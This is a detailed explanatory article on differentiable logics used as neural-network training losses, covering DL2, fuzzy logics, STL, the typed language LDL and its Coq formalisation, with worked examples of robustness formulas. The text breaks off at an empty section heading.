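# The Logic of Differentiable Logics and the machine-checked proofs of its properties

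## Logical requirements as training losses, and why the logics could not be compared

A differentiable logic is a formal language with a rule for turning each formula into a real-valued function that can be used to train a neural network. It lets a person write a requirement such as "a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output" and get from it a number that training can improve. Several such logics appeared between 2019 and 2022, from different research communities, and they differed on matters as basic as which numbers mean "true". *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) proposed a single typed language, LDL, in which the older logics become different interpretations of the same formulas. Three of the paper's five authors and two new colleagues then encoded a core of LDL in Coq (now called Rocq), a program that checks mathematical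 proofs, and corrected some published claims in the process.

### Loss functions and gradients

A neural network is a function f that takes a list of n numbers and returns a list of m numbers. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. For a classifier of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, n is 784 and m is 10, one output per digit. Training uses a dataset of inputs paired with desired outputs, and a loss function that penalises the gap between the network's output and the desired one. The most popular loss for classification is cross-entropy, −Σ yᵢ log f(x)ᵢ, where yᵢ is the true probability of class i and f(x)ᵢ is the probability the network assigns to it. If an image certainly shows a 7, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to 7, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

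The gradient of the loss measures how fast the penalty changes as each weight increases. Training moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the penalty and repeats this many times over the dataset. For this to work, the loss needs a gradient almost everywhere, and the gradient should not vanish while there is still something to improve. Much of the difference between the logics concerns this second condition.

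### Robustness, and how to train for it

The procedure so far uses only the examples in the dataset, and people often know more about a task than the examples contain. Changing one pixel of a photograph, for instance, should hardly ever change the class that an image classifier assigns to it. Ślusarz and colleagues state the requirement this way. Given constants ε and δ, a function f is ε-δ-robust around a point x̂ if, for every x in ℝⁿ,

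‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.

*Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) measures both distances by the L∞ norm, the largest difference in any single coordinate. For images, the definition then requires that if no pixel changes by more than ε, no output changes by more than δ. It applies to one point x̂ at a time, so a network can be robust around one image but not around another. It also covers infinitely many inputs x, so no dataset can contain them all.

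Affeldt and colleagues credit Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, with showing that even the most accurate networks fail to be robust. Verification tools can detect such a failure after training, for example by computing bounds on the outputs over a whole region of inputs, but they do not repair the network. According to Ślusarz and colleagues, the biggest obstacle to verification, ahead of the computational cost, is that most networks do not learn the desired property from the data, so the property to be verified is false.

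Property-driven training puts the requirement into the loss. The properties in question have the shape "for every x, if P(x) then S(x)". In the case of robustness, P(x) is the premise that x lies within ε of x̂, and S(x) is the conclusion that the output lies within δ of f(x̂). With θ for the weights and L_S for a loss that measures how badly S fails, the objective is

min over θ of [ max over x satisfying P(x) of L_S(x) ].

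The inner part looks for the input that breaks the conclusion most, and the outer part adjusts the weights against that input.

In each round, Fischer and colleagues' algorithm draws a small batch of training examples and searches for a counterexample near each one. The search uses projected gradient descent, which takes a step that makes a violation more likely, then moves the point back into the permitted region if it has left. The algorithm then holds the counterexample fixed and takes one gradient step on the weights to lower the requirement's loss there. Suppose δ is 0.2 and the search finds an input that moves the output by 0.5. The DL2 loss is then max(0.5 − 0.2, 0) = 0.3, and the weights shift to reduce it. If the search finds nothing that moves the output by more than 0.15, this loss is zero and doesn't change the weights in that round.

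Fischer and colleagues take simple convex regions, such as the ε-region, out of the formula and use projection to enforce them as hard limits on the search. They do this because writing the premise as a further penalty for leaving the ε-region can produce two penalties of different magnitudes, as in a case they work through. Gradient methods then tend to reduce one greedily and neglect the other.

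Their search also differs slightly from the objective above. It minimises the loss of the *negated* requirement, which reaches zero as soon as the input violates the requirement, so it looks for any counterexample, while the min-max formula calls for the worst one. Either way, the search is approximate. A network with zero loss on every counterexample tried may still have others, so the field treats training and verification as a loop. Vehicle, a specification language for neural networks, supports both steps by turning one written property into input for a verifier and a loss function for training. In practice, training adds the property's loss to the ordinary one, as α · (cross-entropy) + β · (logic loss), and the user picks the weights α and β.

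This leaves open how to define L_S. Robustness has a single comparison as its conclusion, so a loss for it is easy to guess. A requirement with "and", "or" and "not" needs a rule for each connective, and the proposals differ on these rules.

### Three families of logics

Fischer and colleagues, a machine-learning group at ETH Zurich, developed DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic) to train networks on background knowledge and to query trained networks, for example to find an image that is close to a given picture of a deer but that the network classifies as a truck. One of their training constraints was for a classifier with 100 classes, which included baby, boy and woman but not "people". It required the summed probability of the classes for people to be either very small or very large. DL2 translates a constraint into a loss that is zero exactly when the constraint holds and positive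 otherwise. The loss for "and" is the sum of the losses of its two parts.

The DL2 paper defends the sum with the example of requiring two numbers to both equal 1. Probabilistic Soft Logic, an earlier system with values between 0 and 1, translates this requirement as max(x₀ + x₁ − 1, 0). At the starting point (0.2, 0.2), this expression is 0 and stays 0 after any small step, so the gradient is zero and optimisation stops before the requirement is met. DL2's version, |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1|, has gradient (−1, −1) at the same point, so raising either number lowers the loss.

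Fuzzy logics are much older. Logicians, beginning with Łukasiewicz and Gödel, developed them for statements that are true to a degree, with 0 for false and 1 for true. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen later studied them as sources of loss functions. Four matter here, and each defines "and" differently. Gödel logic takes the smaller of the two values, product logic multiplies them, Łukasiewicz logic adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0, and Yager logic generalises the Łukasiewicz rule with a power. The Łukasiewicz rule is the expression that went flat in the DL2 example.

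STL stands for signal temporal logic, a language for describing how a system such as a robot should behave over time. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, used it to supply rewards for reinforcement learning, where a graded score helps more than a pass/fail result. They call such a score a robustness metric. It measures how comfortably the system satisfies a specification, and its sign shows whether the system satisfies it at all. This is unrelated to ε-δ robustness. The traditional metric takes the minimum for "and", so improving any part other than the worst one does not change the score. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem. They replace the minimum with an exponential weighting in which the lowest values count most but the others still count. Later papers use the name STL for a differentiable logic that consists of this conjunction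 and a negation that flips the sign, without the operators for time.

### What stood in the way of a comparison

Anyone building a tool like Vehicle has to choose among these logics. In the talk *On Taming Differentiable Logics*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues list the desirable properties (soundness, good behaviour under composition, and a conjunction that rewards partial progress) and call the choice a trade-off. Working out what each logic gives up requires comparing them, which was not possible in the form in which they were published.

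The first obstacle to comparing the logics was that the same number means different things in each. In a fuzzy logic, 0.3 marks a statement that is more false than true. In DL2 as first published, it is the size of a violation, and in STL it means that the statement holds with a margin of 0.3. Zero means false in fuzzy logic and true in DL2, and in STL it is the borderline between the two.

| Logic | Original truth values | Value of a true statement | In LDL |
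|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0 and above | exactly 0 | 0 and below, with 0 still true |
| Gödel, Łukasiewicz, Yager, product | 0 to 1 | 1 | same range |
| STL | all real numbers | 0 or more | same range, with ∞ added for the constant "true" |

The logics also differed in how they handled negation. In a fuzzy logic or in STL, "not" can be an operation on values, such as 1 − a or −a. DL2 has no such operation. Since every positive loss means "false", a negation working on the loss alone would have to send every positive number to 0 and send 0 to something positive. Such a function jumps at zero and is flat everywhere else, which makes it useless for training. Fischer and colleagues do allow "not" in their formulas, but they remove it by rewriting the formula before computing any loss. "Not (t ≤ t′)" becomes "t′ < t", and "not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)", until only comparisons are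 left. The loss for "not A" therefore depends on how A is written and cannot be computed from the loss for A alone.

STL's conjunction differs from the others even in its grammar. Other logics join formulas two at a time, and for them (A and B) and C has the same value as A and (B and C). STL's conjunction takes any number M of formulas at once and is not associative, meaning that the grouping changes the value. Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity on purpose. They wanted a conjunction of equal values to return that value, so that 1 and 1 give 1. If formulas could also be regrouped freely, then for a small positive ε, the sets {1, 1, 1+ε} and {1, 1+ε, 1+ε} would both collapse to {1, 1+ε}. The two situations would then earn the same reward, although the second is plainly closer to the goal.

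The definition of robustness begins with "for every x", but DL2's constraint language had no symbol for this quantifier. The training algorithm handled it instead, by searching for a counterexample. Van Krieken and colleagues had quantifiers for fuzzy logics, but only over finite sets. Ślusarz and colleagues describe the STL-based logic as purely propositional, meaning that it has no quantifiers. The fuzzy logics also could not express statements about vectors and functions on vectors. According to Ślusarz and colleagues, no existing differentiable logic could formally state the robustness property that had motivated this research.

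Ślusarz and colleagues trace these problems to a more general one. The earlier papers did not separate the language from its meaning, or either of them from its use in training. DL2's rewriting of "not" and its counterexample search are both examples, as is the STL decision to change the grammar of "and" for better gradients. Without that separation, a table of the logics' properties would compare properties defined in different ways. For example, Varnai and Dimarogonas call a metric sound if its value is 0 or more exactly when the formula is satisfied, whereas the corresponding DL2 theorem is that the loss is 0 exactly when the formula is satisfied. Ślusarz and colleagues therefore fix one grammar, with types, quantifiers, vectors and functions, and vary only the interpretation function, which assigns a value to every expression, so the same formula can be interpreted in different logics.

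### Which way is up

In LDL a higher value always means "more true". Training minimises the loss, so the loss is the negated value. Only DL2 has to change to fit this convention. Its losses of 0 or more become truth values of 0 or less, so the violation of 0.3 from the earlier example becomes a truth value of −0.3. "And" is still a sum. "Or" was a product of losses, but the product of two negative numbers is positive, so it now needs a minus sign to keep the result at 0 or below.

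It is easy to forget that a truth value must be negated before it can serve as a loss. Affeldt and colleagues illustrate the STL interpretation with the conclusion of the robustness property, which becomes δ − ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖, and remark that one can use the function directly for training. It is correct as a truth value because it grows as the outputs move closer together, but minimising it unchanged would push them apart. For the same reason, the inner search for the input with the greatest loss must look for the input with the lowest truth value. In LDL, "for every x" similarly means roughly the lowest value that the rest of the formula takes.

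### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from the rules of its logic. The user writes the definitions, claim and proof in a formal language, with the program's help in building the proof. Where a paper proof might say "clearly" or "the other cases are similar", the user or an automated procedure must supply the missing cases. This suits differentiable logics, whose definitions contain many minima, maxima and case distinctions. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) say that the earlier pen-and-paper attempt was "drowned in low-level case analysis" and contained errors. This was their first reason for turning to a proof assistant. They chose Coq partly for its Mathematical Components libraries (MathComp), which already contain much of the algebra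 and real analysis that the proofs need.

The program cannot check whether a definition captures what its author intended. A proof about a formula on paper also does not cover the Python code that computes the loss during training, much less show that a network trained on that loss will be robust.

### Chronology

- **2019.** Fischer and colleagues present DL2 at the International Conference on Machine Learning.
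- **2020.** Varnai and Dimarogonas publish their conjunction for signal temporal logic at the American Control Conference.
- **2022.** Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen publish their analysis of fuzzy operators as loss functions in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.
- **2023.** Ślusarz and colleagues introduce LDL, with proofs on paper and a first implementation in Vehicle.
- **2024.** Affeldt and colleagues present the Coq formalisation at the conference on Interactive Theorem Proving. It covers a core of LDL and omits the quantifiers.
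- **2026.** The extended version, now under the name Rocq, adds an algebraic account of the logics and new proof calculi for DL2 and for a limiting case of STL. It still omits quantifiers, which its authors call a long-standing open problem close to resolution. A separate paper of the same year takes them up.

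## The typed language and its interchangeable interpretations

A formula in LDL mixes calculation, such as subtracting one pixel value from another or feeding an image to a network, with logic, such as comparing two numbers or joining two requirements with "and". The calculation means the same thing in every differentiable logic. DL2, the fuzzy logics and STL differ only in their set of truth values and how they interpret comparisons and connectives, so switching between them requires replacing about a dozen definitions.

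### Types and expressions

LDL has four simple types. Bool is the type of formulas, and Real is the type of real numbers. Vec n is the type of lists of exactly n real numbers, and Index n is the type of positions in such a list, counted from 0 to n − 1. Function types are written with an arrow, so a classifier that sorts 784-pixel images into 10 digits has the type Vec 784 → Vec 10. A function with several arguments takes them one at a time. For example, Vec 784 → Vec 784 → Real → Bool is the type of a function that takes two images and a number and returns a truth value. The entries of a Vec must be reals, not vectors, so a 28-by-28 image must be represented as a single list of 784 numbers.

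Expressions start from constants, variables and the names of networks. The keyword lam (for lambda) builds a function, so lam (x : Real) . x × x is the squaring function. The expression f x applies the function f to the argument x, and let names an intermediate result. Square brackets build a vector, and v ! i is the entry of v at position i. The rest is arithmetic (+, −, ×), six comparisons (==, ≠, ≤, ≥, <, >), the connectives ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ¬ (not) and ⇒ (implies), and the quantifiers ∀ (for every) and ∃ (there is). No earlier differentiable logic had lam or let. With them, one can define a notion such as "within distance a" once and reuse it throughout a formula.

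### The typing rules and a lookup they reject

The type system separates the expressions that make sense from those that do not. Its statements have the form

Ξ, Δ ⊩ e : τ,

which reads "given Ξ and Δ, the expression e has type τ". Ξ and Δ are contexts, that is, lists of assumptions. Δ records the type of each variable currently in scope. Ξ records a pair (m, n) for each network name, where m is the number of the network's inputs and n the number of its outputs. If Ξ assigns (784, 10) to f, then f has type Vec 784 → Vec 10, whatever the network looks like inside.

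Each kind of expression has a typing rule. For application, if e₁ has type τ₁ → τ₂ and e₂ has type τ₁, then e₁ e₂ has type τ₂. For ∀, if e has type Bool when Δ includes x with type τ, then ∀ (x : τ) . e has type Bool. The ∀ rule does not allow τ to be a function type, so a formula can quantify over all images but not over all networks.

Suppose v has type Vec 784 and someone writes v ! 784 for the last pixel, forgetting that positions start at 0. The lookup operation has type Vec n → Index n → Real, so looking up an element of v requires an argument of type Index 784. The rule for indices gives that type only to the numbers 0 to 783. The expression v ! 784 therefore has no type, and the mistake can be found before anyone computes a loss. An ordinary Python program would fail only when it reached the bad lookup.

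The rules also keep truth values apart from ordinary numbers. Every logic here uses numbers as truth values, but (6 ≤ 5) has type Bool and + needs two Reals, so (6 ≤ 5) + 1 has no type. A formula also cannot test whether a truth value is above 0.5. Such a test would make sense for a logic on [0,1] but not for DL2, where no value is above 0, so the same formula could no longer be interpreted in both.

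### Robustness for a 784-pixel image, line by line

The main example of Ślusarz and colleagues is robustness around an image x̂. Their formula begins with a helper function:

`let (bounded : Vec 784 → Vec 784 → Real → Bool) =`

This line gives the helper a name and a type. Given two vectors and a number, *bounded* will return the truth value of "these vectors are within that distance of each other". Its body starts by naming the three arguments:

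`lam (v : Vec 784) . lam (u : Vec 784) . lam (a : Real) .`

Then comes the test itself:

`∀ (i : Index 784) . let (d : Real) = v ! i − u ! i in −a ≤ d ∧ d ≤ a`

For every position i, the difference d between the two entries must lie between −a and a. LDL has no built-in distance, so the formula spells out the L∞ norm as 1,568 comparisons, two for each pixel. The type of i guarantees that both lookups stay in bounds. With the helper in place, the main formula takes its own arguments:

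`in lam (ε : Real) . lam (δ : Real) . lam (x̂ : Vec 784) .`

These are the two tolerances and the image around which the network should be robust. The whole expression therefore has type Real → Real → Vec 784 → Bool, and it yields a truth value only after someone supplies all three. The last line is the requirement:

`∀ (x : Vec 784) . (bounded x x̂ ε) ⇒ (bounded (f x) (f x̂) δ)`

Here x ranges over all possible images, including ones that look like noise. f is a network name and gets its type from Ξ, so no lam or quantifier introduces it.

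Ślusarz and colleagues go on to evaluate the formula for a network with 10 outputs, but the last line is then ill-typed, because f x has type Vec 10 and *bounded* expects a Vec 784. Type checking would have caught this error. The fix is to add a second helper with 10 in place of 784. One helper cannot accept both lengths, because LDL's types contain specific numbers and the language has no length variables.

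The same requirement can be written in more than one way, and the choice can affect its value. Affeldt and colleagues (2024) define the L∞ norm as a function inside the language and then make a single comparison, norm ≤ δ, instead of comparing each output with δ separately. Suppose δ is 0.2 and each of the 10 outputs moves by 0.5. DL2 interprets "and" as addition, so the separate comparisons give 10 × (−0.3) = −3, while the single comparison gives −0.3. The two formulas agree about which networks are robust, but the loss from the separate comparisons is ten times as large here.

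### Networks, random variables and bound values

The interpretation function maps each type to a set of values. Real maps to the real numbers, Vec n to the lists of n reals, Index n to the set {0, …, n − 1}, and a function type to the functions between the corresponding sets. Only Bool depends on the logic, and its set is that logic's truth domain.

The expression f x has no value until someone says which network f is and which image x is. LDL keeps this information in a semantic context with three parts:

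- N maps each network name to an actual function, for example a trained PyTorch model with 784 inputs and 10 outputs.
- Q maps each variable that ranges over infinitely many values to a random variable. In the robustness formula, Q gives x a random 784-pixel image from the distribution behind the training data.
- Γ maps each bound variable to its current value.

Γ starts empty and grows as the interpretation works inwards. A let computes its value and stores it in Γ, and a lam becomes a function that stores its argument in Γ and then evaluates its body. When the interpretation reaches the premise, *bounded* x x̂ ε, Γ holds the meaning of the helper, the value of ε, the image x̂, the current x, and δ, which the premise does not use.

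The language keeps networks separate from other parameters because training differentiates the loss with respect to the network's weights and holds ε, δ and x̂ fixed. Ślusarz and colleagues accordingly define a loss function as any function from a set of networks and a set of parameters to a real number. Cross-entropy takes one network and a labelled example. A property can also involve two networks, as when a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Given a helper *close* that compares two lists of 10 outputs, the formula ∀ (x : Vec 784) . *close* (s x) (t x) δ requires the outputs of the student s to stay within δ of those of the teacher t on every image.

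Most of the language has the same meaning in every logic: variables, constants, network names, lam, application, let, vectors, lookup, addition and multiplication. The truth domain, the constants for true and false, the comparisons and the connectives depend on the logic. Quantifiers follow one scheme in every logic. Over a finite type, ∀ is a conjunction, so the ∀ over Index 784 in *bounded* joins 784 formulas with the logic's own "and". Over infinitely many values, ∀ is roughly the lowest value that the body takes. Ślusarz and colleagues say this shared core makes their implementation in Vehicle highly modular.

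### Type soundness

The typing rules and the interpretation function are defined separately, so their agreement has to be proved. Ślusarz and colleagues do this with a type soundness theorem. For every differentiable logic L, if Ξ, Δ ⊩ e : τ, and N, Q and Γ supply values of the right kind for the networks, the quantified variables and the bound variables, then the value of e in L belongs to the set for τ. So a well-typed expression of type Real always evaluates to a real number, and a well-typed formula to a truth value of L.

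The proof is by induction, with one case for each typing rule. In the case for function application, e₁ e₂, the induction hypothesis implies that e₁ evaluates to a function from the set for τ₁ to the set for τ₂, and that e₂ evaluates to a member of the set for τ₁. Applying the function gives a member of the set for τ₂, the type the rule assigns to e₁ e₂.

The theorem is weaker than it appears in two ways. For connectives and comparisons, the proof relies on their definitions without checking that the results stay inside the truth domain, and the first comparison formulas for fuzzy logics could give values outside [0,1]. The typing rules also allow ¬ in every formula, but DL2 assigns it no value, so for DL2 the theorem can hold only after the formula is rewritten to remove every ¬. In the Coq version, Affeldt and colleagues handle this by adding a marker to Bool that records whether the logic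 has a negation.

### The definitions that change

The table below gives the definitions for two conjuncts or disjuncts, as of 2024. The letters a and b are truth values, x and y are real numbers, and p is a constant of at least 1 that the user of Yager logic chooses. R(x, y) stands for the comparison rule that the four fuzzy logics share, and and_S for the STL conjunction, since both are too long to fit in the table.

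| Logic | a and b | a or b | not a | x ≤ y | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 − a | R(x, y) | 1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 1 − a | R(x, y) | 1 | 0 |
| Yager | max(1 − ((1 − a)^p + (1 − b)^p)^(1/p), 0) | min((a^p + b^p)^(1/p), 1) | 1 − a | R(x, y) | 1 | 0 |
| Product | a · b | a + b − a · b | 1 − a | R(x, y) | 1 | 0 |
| DL2 | a + b | −(a · b) | none | −max(x − y, 0) | 0 | −∞ |
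| STL | and_S(a, b) | −and_S(−a, −b) | −a | y − x | +∞ | −∞ |

With p = 1, the Yager rules become the Łukasiewicz rules. For longer lists, DL2 adds the values for "and" and multiplies them for "or", with a sign that keeps the product at 0 or below. Its "or" is 0, which means true, if any value is 0.

LDL added several entries that the original logics lacked. Only DL2 had comparisons, so Ślusarz and colleagues had to invent them for the others. DL2 had no value for "false", and STL had none for "true" or "false". Infinity is a natural choice for these constants but is awkward in proofs, so Affeldt and colleagues also worked with finite substitutes, −1 for "false" in both logics and 1 for "true" in STL, and checked that their soundness results hold with either choice.

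The fuzzy comparison has to squeeze a difference of any size into the range from 0 to 1. The 2024 rule does this by dividing the difference by the sum:

R(x, y) = max(1 − max((x − y)/(x + y), 0), 0).

If x = −y, the division is undefined, and the rule returns 1 when x ≤ y and 0 otherwise. For positive numbers, R is 1 when the comparison holds and decreases as x rises further above y. R gives the wrong result for some negative numbers. For example, it makes −2 ≤ −5 completely true.

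Implication also varies between the logics. In 2023 it was max(1 − a, b) in Gödel logic, min(1 − a + b, 1) in Łukasiewicz logic and 1 − a + a · b in product logic, while Yager logic used "(not a) or b". If the premise has value 0.8 and the conclusion 0.5, the results are 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and, for Yager logic with p = 2, about 0.54. Affeldt and colleagues left ⇒ out of their 2024 syntax because STL's unusual "and" and "or" do not always support an implication that behaves as in classical logic.

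The 2026 version by Affeldt and colleagues changes the notation, which can mislead readers comparing the papers. In all four fuzzy logics, ∧ is now the minimum, and the conjunctions in the table above are written ⊙. Negation in Gödel and product logic is now 1 when the value is 0, and 0 otherwise. The negation of a statement with value 0.1 therefore has value 0.9 in the 2024 version and 0 in the 2026 version. These are the traditional definitions from the algebraic study of fuzzy logic. The older negation has an advantage for training because it has a slope everywhere, while the new one is flat except for a jump at 0.

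### The STL conjunction

STL's "and" takes a whole list a₁, …, a_M. Its formula uses the lowest value in the list, a_min, and the relative distance of each value from it:

ãᵢ = (aᵢ − a_min) / a_min.

The result depends on the sign of a_min:

- If a_min < 0, it is Σ a_min · e^(ãᵢ) · e^(ν·ãᵢ) divided by Σ e^(ν·ãᵢ).
- If a_min > 0, it is Σ aᵢ · e^(−ν·ãᵢ) divided by Σ e^(−ν·ãᵢ).
- If a_min = 0, it is 0.

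When a_min > 0, every conjunct holds, and the conjunction is a weighted average of their values. The lowest value has ã = 0 and therefore weight 1, and the weights of the other values shrink exponentially as those values rise above the lowest. The user sets the positive constant ν, and a large ν makes the other weights tiny, which brings the average close to the minimum. For the values 1 and 2 with ν = 1, the weights are 1 and e^(−1) ≈ 0.37, and the average is about 1.27.

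When a_min is negative, dividing by it makes every ãᵢ zero or negative, which is why the sign in front of ν changes. The weights work as before, but the formula now averages a_min · e^(ãᵢ) instead of aᵢ, and this term is negative even when aᵢ is positive. The replacement matters when ν is small. For the values −1 and 10 with ν = 0.1, a plain weighted average would be about +1.75, which means "true" in STL, although one of the two conjuncts is false. The actual formula gives about −0.75. Every term in the sum has the sign of a_min, so a large positive value for one conjunct cannot make the result positive when another conjunct is false.

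STL defines "or" by negating the values, combining them with and_S, and negating the result. For −1 and −2 with ν = 1, this gives about −1.27.

### Negation in DL2

DL2 pushes every "not" down to the comparisons, so it needs a value for the opposite of each comparison. The opposite of == is ≠, which is −ξ when the two numbers are equal and 0 when they differ, where ξ is a positive constant. A strict comparison x < y is short for "x ≤ y and x ≠ y". Affeldt and colleagues give the example of ¬(3 = 3), which DL2 replaces with 3 ≠ 3 and evaluates to −ξ.

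This works well for plain comparisons. DL2 turns ¬(6 ≤ 5) into 5 < 6, whose value is 0, or "true". Gödel logic gives the same true statement the value 1 − R(6, 5), which is only about 0.09.

Ślusarz and colleagues give the rewriting as a function on LDL formulas and point out that it cannot be defined for every formula. It can push negation through "and" and "or" but not through a lam, because the negation of a function has no meaning. In the robustness formula, someone therefore has to replace the name *bounded* with its body before negating it.

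That negation is unavoidable, because DL2 has no implication either, and "if P then S" becomes "(not P) or S". Take a network with a single input and a single output, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. Let x lie 0.05 above x̂, and let the output move by 0.5. The premise holds and the conclusion fails, so the requirement is false at x. With d for the input difference, the rewritten formula is

d < −0.1 ∨ 0.1 < d ∨ (the output moves by at most 0.2).

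Its three parts have the values −0.15, −0.05 and −0.3, and "or" combines them into −0.00225. A violation of 0.3 shrinks to about 0.002 because the other two factors are small.

The product contains two such factors for every input, so it gets much closer to 0 as inputs are added. If each of 784 pixels lies 0.05 above its original value, the result is about −10^(−1666). Standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds this to 0, which is the value of a true statement in DL2. The training procedure of Fischer and colleagues avoids this problem because it enforces the ε-region by projection and keeps only the conclusion in the formula.

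As an example, Ślusarz and colleagues translate the full robustness formula into DL2. Their printed expression multiplies the value of the unnegated premise by the value of the conclusion, which is the translation of "P or S". With the ≤ from the table above, the premise has value 0 everywhere inside the ε-region, so the product would be 0 there and every network would count as robust.

### One formula in six logics

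In the formula (6 ≤ 5) ∧ (7 ≤ 5), both comparisons are false, the second by a larger margin. The formula has type Bool because the numbers are Reals, each comparison is a Bool, and ∧ joins two Bools into one.

In the fuzzy logics, the first comparison has the value 1 − 1/11 ≈ 0.909 and the second 1 − 2/12 ≈ 0.833. Gödel logic takes the smaller value, 0.833. Łukasiewicz logic adds the two and subtracts 1, which gives 0.742. Yager logic with p = 2 squares the shortfalls from 1, which are 1/11 and 1/6, adds the squares, and subtracts the square root of the sum from 1, which gives 0.810. Product logic multiplies the two values, which gives 0.758.

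In DL2 the two comparisons evaluate to −1 and −2, and the conjunction is their sum, −3. STL starts from the same two values. The lower is −2, so ã is −0.5 for the first conjunct and 0 for the second. With ν = 1, the numerator is −2 · e^(−0.5) · e^(−0.5) − 2 ≈ −2.736, the denominator is e^(−0.5) + 1 ≈ 1.607, and the result is about −1.70. With ν = 10, the result is about −1.99.

The last column of the next table gives the values of a formula that is true, (3 ≤ 5) ∧ (4 ≤ 5).

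| Logic | 6 ≤ 5 | 7 ≤ 5 | (6 ≤ 5) ∧ (7 ≤ 5) | (3 ≤ 5) ∧ (4 ≤ 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.742 | 1 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.810 | 1 |
| Product | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.758 | 1 |
| DL2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| STL, ν = 1 | −1 | −2 | −1.70 | 1.27 |

All six logics separate the false formula from the true one if each value is read on its own scale. Both comparisons are false but have values above 0.8, so 0.833 does not mean "83 per cent true" and 0.5 is not a dividing line. Only STL measures the margin by which a true formula holds. The other five give (3 ≤ 5) ∧ (4 ≤ 5) the same value as (1 ≤ 5) ∧ (2 ≤ 5).

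Within one logic, the numbers rank situations, and training uses this ranking. If the 7 drops to 6, the formula is still false but closer to being true, and its value rises in every logic: from 0.833 to 0.909 in Gödel logic, from −3 to −2 in DL2 and from −1.70 to −1 in STL.

The four fuzzy logics have the same range and the same comparison rule, so their values in the fourth column differ only because they interpret "and" differently. Gödel's value is always the highest of the four, and Łukasiewicz's is never above that of product logic. Either Yager or product logic can give the higher value. For two conjuncts worth 0.2 each, product logic gives 0.04 and Yager logic with p = 2 gives 0, the reverse of their order in the table. Giving a false formula a higher value doesn't make a logic better or worse.

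The sizes of the numbers cannot be compared across the families. If the formula becomes (600 ≤ 500) ∧ (700 ≤ 500), perhaps because someone changed the unit of measurement, the fuzzy values stay the same, but the DL2 value becomes −300 and the STL value about −170.

Even among the fuzzy logics, the comparison rule can matter more than the choice of "and". In a revised version of the 2023 paper, Ślusarz and colleagues replace the ratio in this rule with a hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out towards 1. A violated x ≤ y then has the value 1 − tanh|x − y|, about 0.24 for 6 ≤ 5 and 0.04 for 7 ≤ 5. The Gödel value of the worked formula falls from 0.833 to 0.036, and the Łukasiewicz and Yager values fall to 0, completely false. Comparing published results for "Gödel logic" therefore requires knowing which comparison rule each experiment used.

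The scales also affect the weights α and β that combine the logical loss with cross-entropy. For the worked formula, the DL2 loss is 3 and the Gödel loss, the negated truth value, is −0.833. The negative value is harmless because adding a constant to a loss does not change its gradient, but the difference in steepness matters. If the 7 falls by a small amount, the DL2 loss falls by the same amount and the Gödel loss by only about 0.07 times as much. The same β therefore gives the requirement about fourteen times as much influence on that number in DL2 as in Gödel logic.

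## Quantifiers over infinitely many inputs

The robustness formula contains "for every" twice, once over the 784 positions in an image and once over all possible images, and LDL interprets the two by unrelated rules. Ślusarz and colleagues extended van Krieken and colleagues' finite quantifiers to the other logics but had to invent the rule for images.

### Finite quantifiers

LDL has two finite types, Index n and Bool. Over these types, "for every" is a repeated "and", as in *bounded*, and "there is" is a repeated "or". In STL, grouping changes the value of a repeated "and", so "for every" has to mean a single conjunction of all the copies of the quantifier's body. A variable of type Bool takes only the logic's constants for true and false, not the values between them.

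The result depends on the number of copies. Suppose each of 784 copies has the value 0.99. Their conjunction is 0.99 in Gödel logic, about 0.0004 in product logic and 0 in Łukasiewicz logic, where 100 copies are enough to reach 0. In DL2, 784 violations of 0.01 add up to −7.84. One cannot extend the rule to infinitely many inputs by testing finer and finer grids, because if a whole region of inputs broke the requirement, even slightly, the DL2 sum would fall to −∞ and the product to 0.

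### The shrinking ball

For a variable of type Real or Vec n, the definition uses the random variable X that the context Q supplies. X has a density p, a function whose integral over a region is the probability that X falls there. Let g(x) be the value of the formula's body at input x, let x_min be an input where g is lowest, and let B(γ) be the ball of all points within distance γ of x_min. The value of "for every x" is then

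lim (γ → 0) ∫ over B(γ) of p(x) · g(x) dx.

Ślusarz and colleagues call this the minimised expected value. "There is" has the same definition with a highest point, x_max, in place of x_min.

The Logic of Differentiable Logics gives several reasons for defining quantifiers this way. Only g depends on the logic, so one definition serves all of them. The definition uses only the value of the body, so quantifiers can be nested freely. It does not assume that the formula is about robustness, or even about a network. It also matches DL2's training method, which the paper presents as a special case. In that method, the adversarial search finds the worst perturbation, which is the lowest point of g in the ε-region, and training then minimises an expected loss. The paper rejects the plain minimum because it "will not generalise over the DL2 implementation (or any other optimisation method)".

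The comparison with DL2 conflates the perturbed input x with the training example x̂. DL2 searches over x and averages only over x̂. In LDL's robustness formula x̂ is a parameter, so that averaging happens outside the formula.

Ślusarz and colleagues also reject the approach of Logic Tensor Networks, a framework by Badreddine and colleagues that maps every variable to a finite list of numbers, so that a quantifier over the reals becomes a finite one. They object that a loss function should approximate the unknown distribution behind the data, not just the data. This objection has some merit for robustness, since a network can meet the requirement at every listed image and violate it at another image very close to one of them.

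### A test on the interval from 0 to 1

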